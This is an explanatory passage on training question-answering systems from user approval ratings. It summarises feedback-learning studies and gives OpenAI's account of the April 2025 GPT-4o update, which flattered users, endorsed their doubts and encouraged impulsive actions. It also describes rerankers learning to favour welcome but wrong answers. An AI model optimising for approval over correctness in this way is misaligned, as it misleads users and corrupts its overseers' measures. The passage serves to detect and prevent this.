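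| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 64 SQuAD examples | SQuAD | Simulated | 18.0 | 81.6 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | SearchQA | SQuAD | Simulated | 45 | 84 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | SQuAD | SearchQA | Simulated | 23.5 | 4.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | 64 NewsQA examples | NewsQA | Simulated | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| Gao and colleagues, 2023 | A small labelled set | New questions about Wikipedia | People | 39 | 67 |

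These systems are old, so the figures are a poor guide to how accurate a current one would be. They do show that a system can learn a great deal from plain "right" or "wrong" feedback, and that the same procedure can ruin a system's performance.

The 2022 simulations used a simple learning rule. For a question $q$ and a passage $c$, the network shows the answer $\hat{y}$ to which it gives the highest probability, $\pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid q, c)$. The user's verdict becomes a reward $r$, which is 1 for a right answer and −0.1 for a wrong one. The software then adjusts the network's internal numbers, $\theta$:

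$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{y} \mid q, c)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the direction of change that raises the answer's log-probability fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. A positive reward makes the shown answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it slightly less likely.

Suppose a reranker that learns this way gives three entries probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 for some question, and shows the first. If the rule is applied directly to the three scores with a step size of 1, approval raises that entry's probability to 0.68. Disapproval lowers it only to 0.48 and spreads the difference over the other two entries. Unlike approval, disapproval rules out one candidate without identifying a right answer.

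This is one reason a weak system may fail to improve. If nearly all its answers are wrong, it gets few of the verdicts most useful for training. Campos and colleagues worked around this by showing varied answers to the same question. In the QuAC experiment, they sampled 50 per question on each of three passes through the data. A real system would need many users to ask the same question, which happens with questions about library closing times but rarely with unusual ones.

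### Unfamiliar questions and mistaken verdicts

Learning from feedback could be especially valuable when the questions change, because users are judging answers to the new questions. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a system on each of the six collections and then letting it learn from simulated user feedback on each of the others. F1 rose by more than two points in 22 of the 30 combinations. For a system trained on TriviaQA, F1 on HotpotQA rose from 0.2 to 73. In Campos and colleagues' test, feedback on cooking questions also helped with other subjects. It raised F1 on travel questions from 35.6 to 47.2, and on both travel and film questions it worked as well as further training on the full reference answers.

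The failures were mostly on TriviaQA and SearchQA. Programs built these two collections by matching answers to web text, so their labels contain more mistakes, which the simulated users passed on to the system. The timing of the training also mattered. A system that started from 1,024 SearchQA examples rose from 65.0 to 70.3 when it updated as the feedback arrived. It fell to 4.1 when it trained only after all the feedback had been collected, which is easier for an operator to arrange. On four of the other collections, however, the delayed method was often better if the system started out reasonably good.

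To test mistaken verdicts separately, the researchers reversed 8% or 20% of them at random. Where learning had worked with perfect feedback, it usually still worked. But a system that started from only 64 examples could fail at the higher rate, as it did on SQuAD. The rewards suggest why:

| Share of verdicts reversed | Average reward for a right answer | Average reward for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
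| 0% | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| 8% | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.12 |

If users misjudge more than one in 11 answers, wrong answers receive a positive reward on average. Correct answers still receive a higher average reward, so a system that often answers correctly can keep learning, but one that is usually wrong mostly reinforces its errors.

Real users don't make mistakes at random. If 70% of Saturday visitors approve when the system gives them the weekday closing time, that wrong answer earns an average reward of 0.67. More feedback only strengthens the error, because the system keeps showing the same answer and better answers can't earn a reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise in real feedback is likely to be more systematic than random reversals. They tried three distortions modelled on how people rate translations, and these made little difference. However, none represents users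 who all accept the same false answer.

The 2023 study comes closer to that situation, because the researchers told the workers to ask questions whose answers they didn't know. Over nine rounds, the workers had more than 1,800 exchanges with the system, which learned from their verdicts after each round. The researchers inspected 100 exchanges from the first round and found that 18% of the verdicts were mistaken. F1 still rose from 39 to 67.

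This is good evidence that people can correct a system without knowing the answers beforehand. But the workers had an advantage over the library's visitors, because the system highlighted its answer in a Wikipedia paragraph that they could read to check it. They could also use the paragraph to judge an abstention. When the system declined to give the percentage of white residents in Reno, a worker marked the abstention wrong, presumably because the paragraph gave the figure as 74.2%. A library visitor who gets no answer can't check whether the store contains one.

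The study also shows how to learn from a verdict that leaves the cause of an error open. The network first decided whether the paragraph answered the question, and if so, it chose the answer. Each decision earned its own reward:

| Decision | "Correct" | "Partially correct" | "Wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question has no answer here | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The question has an answer here | 1 | 1 | 0 |
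| This is the answer | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

When a worker rejected an answer, the network might have chosen the wrong words from a useful paragraph, or there might have been no answer to find. The decision to answer therefore received a reward of zero, and the network learned only to avoid those words. Similarly, a thumbs-down on an FAQ system doesn't show whether the system should have chosen another entry or abstained, so someone has to review the question before deciding whether to add a paraphrase to an existing entry or create a new question-answer pair.

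### When training rewards approval

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

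Users' ratings were one suspected cause of sycophancy in an updated version of GPT-4o. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days before that assessment, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

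Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial measured ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so users' approval had influenced both the model's training and the test of that training.

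The account is OpenAI's own and preliminary, and it gives no figures that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It also concerns a model that writes its own answers. A question-matching system chooses among answers that people wrote in advance, so it can't learn to write flattering ones, but it can learn to choose the more welcome one. For example, the correct answer to "How do I renew my card?" is that the visitor must go to the front desk with photo identification. The entry for renewing loans, which only requires clicking "Renew", is more pleasant to read. If visitors rate the two answers accordingly, a reranker trained on the ratings will gradually rank the loan entry higher.

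### Telling correction from approval

An operator could test whether feedback corrects errors by running three copies of the same system and assigning visitors to them at random. One copy would stay unchanged. Staff would spend equal hours repairing the other two, one using visitors' feedback and the other using their own checks of randomly chosen answers. Comparing the two repaired copies would show whether feedback is a better use of staff time than random checks.

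After a few months, librarians would check 1,000 answers from each copy against the library's rules, without knowing which copy produced which answer. They would also check a sample of abstentions, since a copy could reduce its errors by answering fewer questions. The 2023 study also measured accuracy without relying on the verdicts used to train the system. After typing their question, some workers were asked to answer it themselves instead of being shown the system's answer, and two more people answered each of those questions.

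The operator should compare correctness with approval. With invented figures, and assuming that every visitor rates the answer, the results might look like this:

| Result | Answers that are right | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | All answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 90% | 84% | 40% | 80% |
| Feedback corrected errors | 94% | 84% | 40% | 81% |
| Feedback only raised approval | 90% | 88% | 70% | 86% |

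An operator who looked only at the last column would prefer the system that corrected nothing. Removing four errors per 100 answers raises approval by less than two points, because visitors already approved of some of those errors. A test with 1,000 checked answers per copy could detect the difference between 90% and 94%, since the margin of error on that difference would be about 2.4 points.

The number of approved errors is a better guide than the approval rate for wrong answers. If the staff fix the errors that visitors notice, the remaining errors are the ones visitors accept, so the rate rises even though the system has improved. Per 1,000 answers, the number of approved errors is 40 for the unchanged copy, 24 if feedback corrected errors, and 70 if feedback only raised approval. Fixing noticed errors can't increase that number, so if it rises and the visitors' questions are comparable,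 the system has started to make errors that people like.
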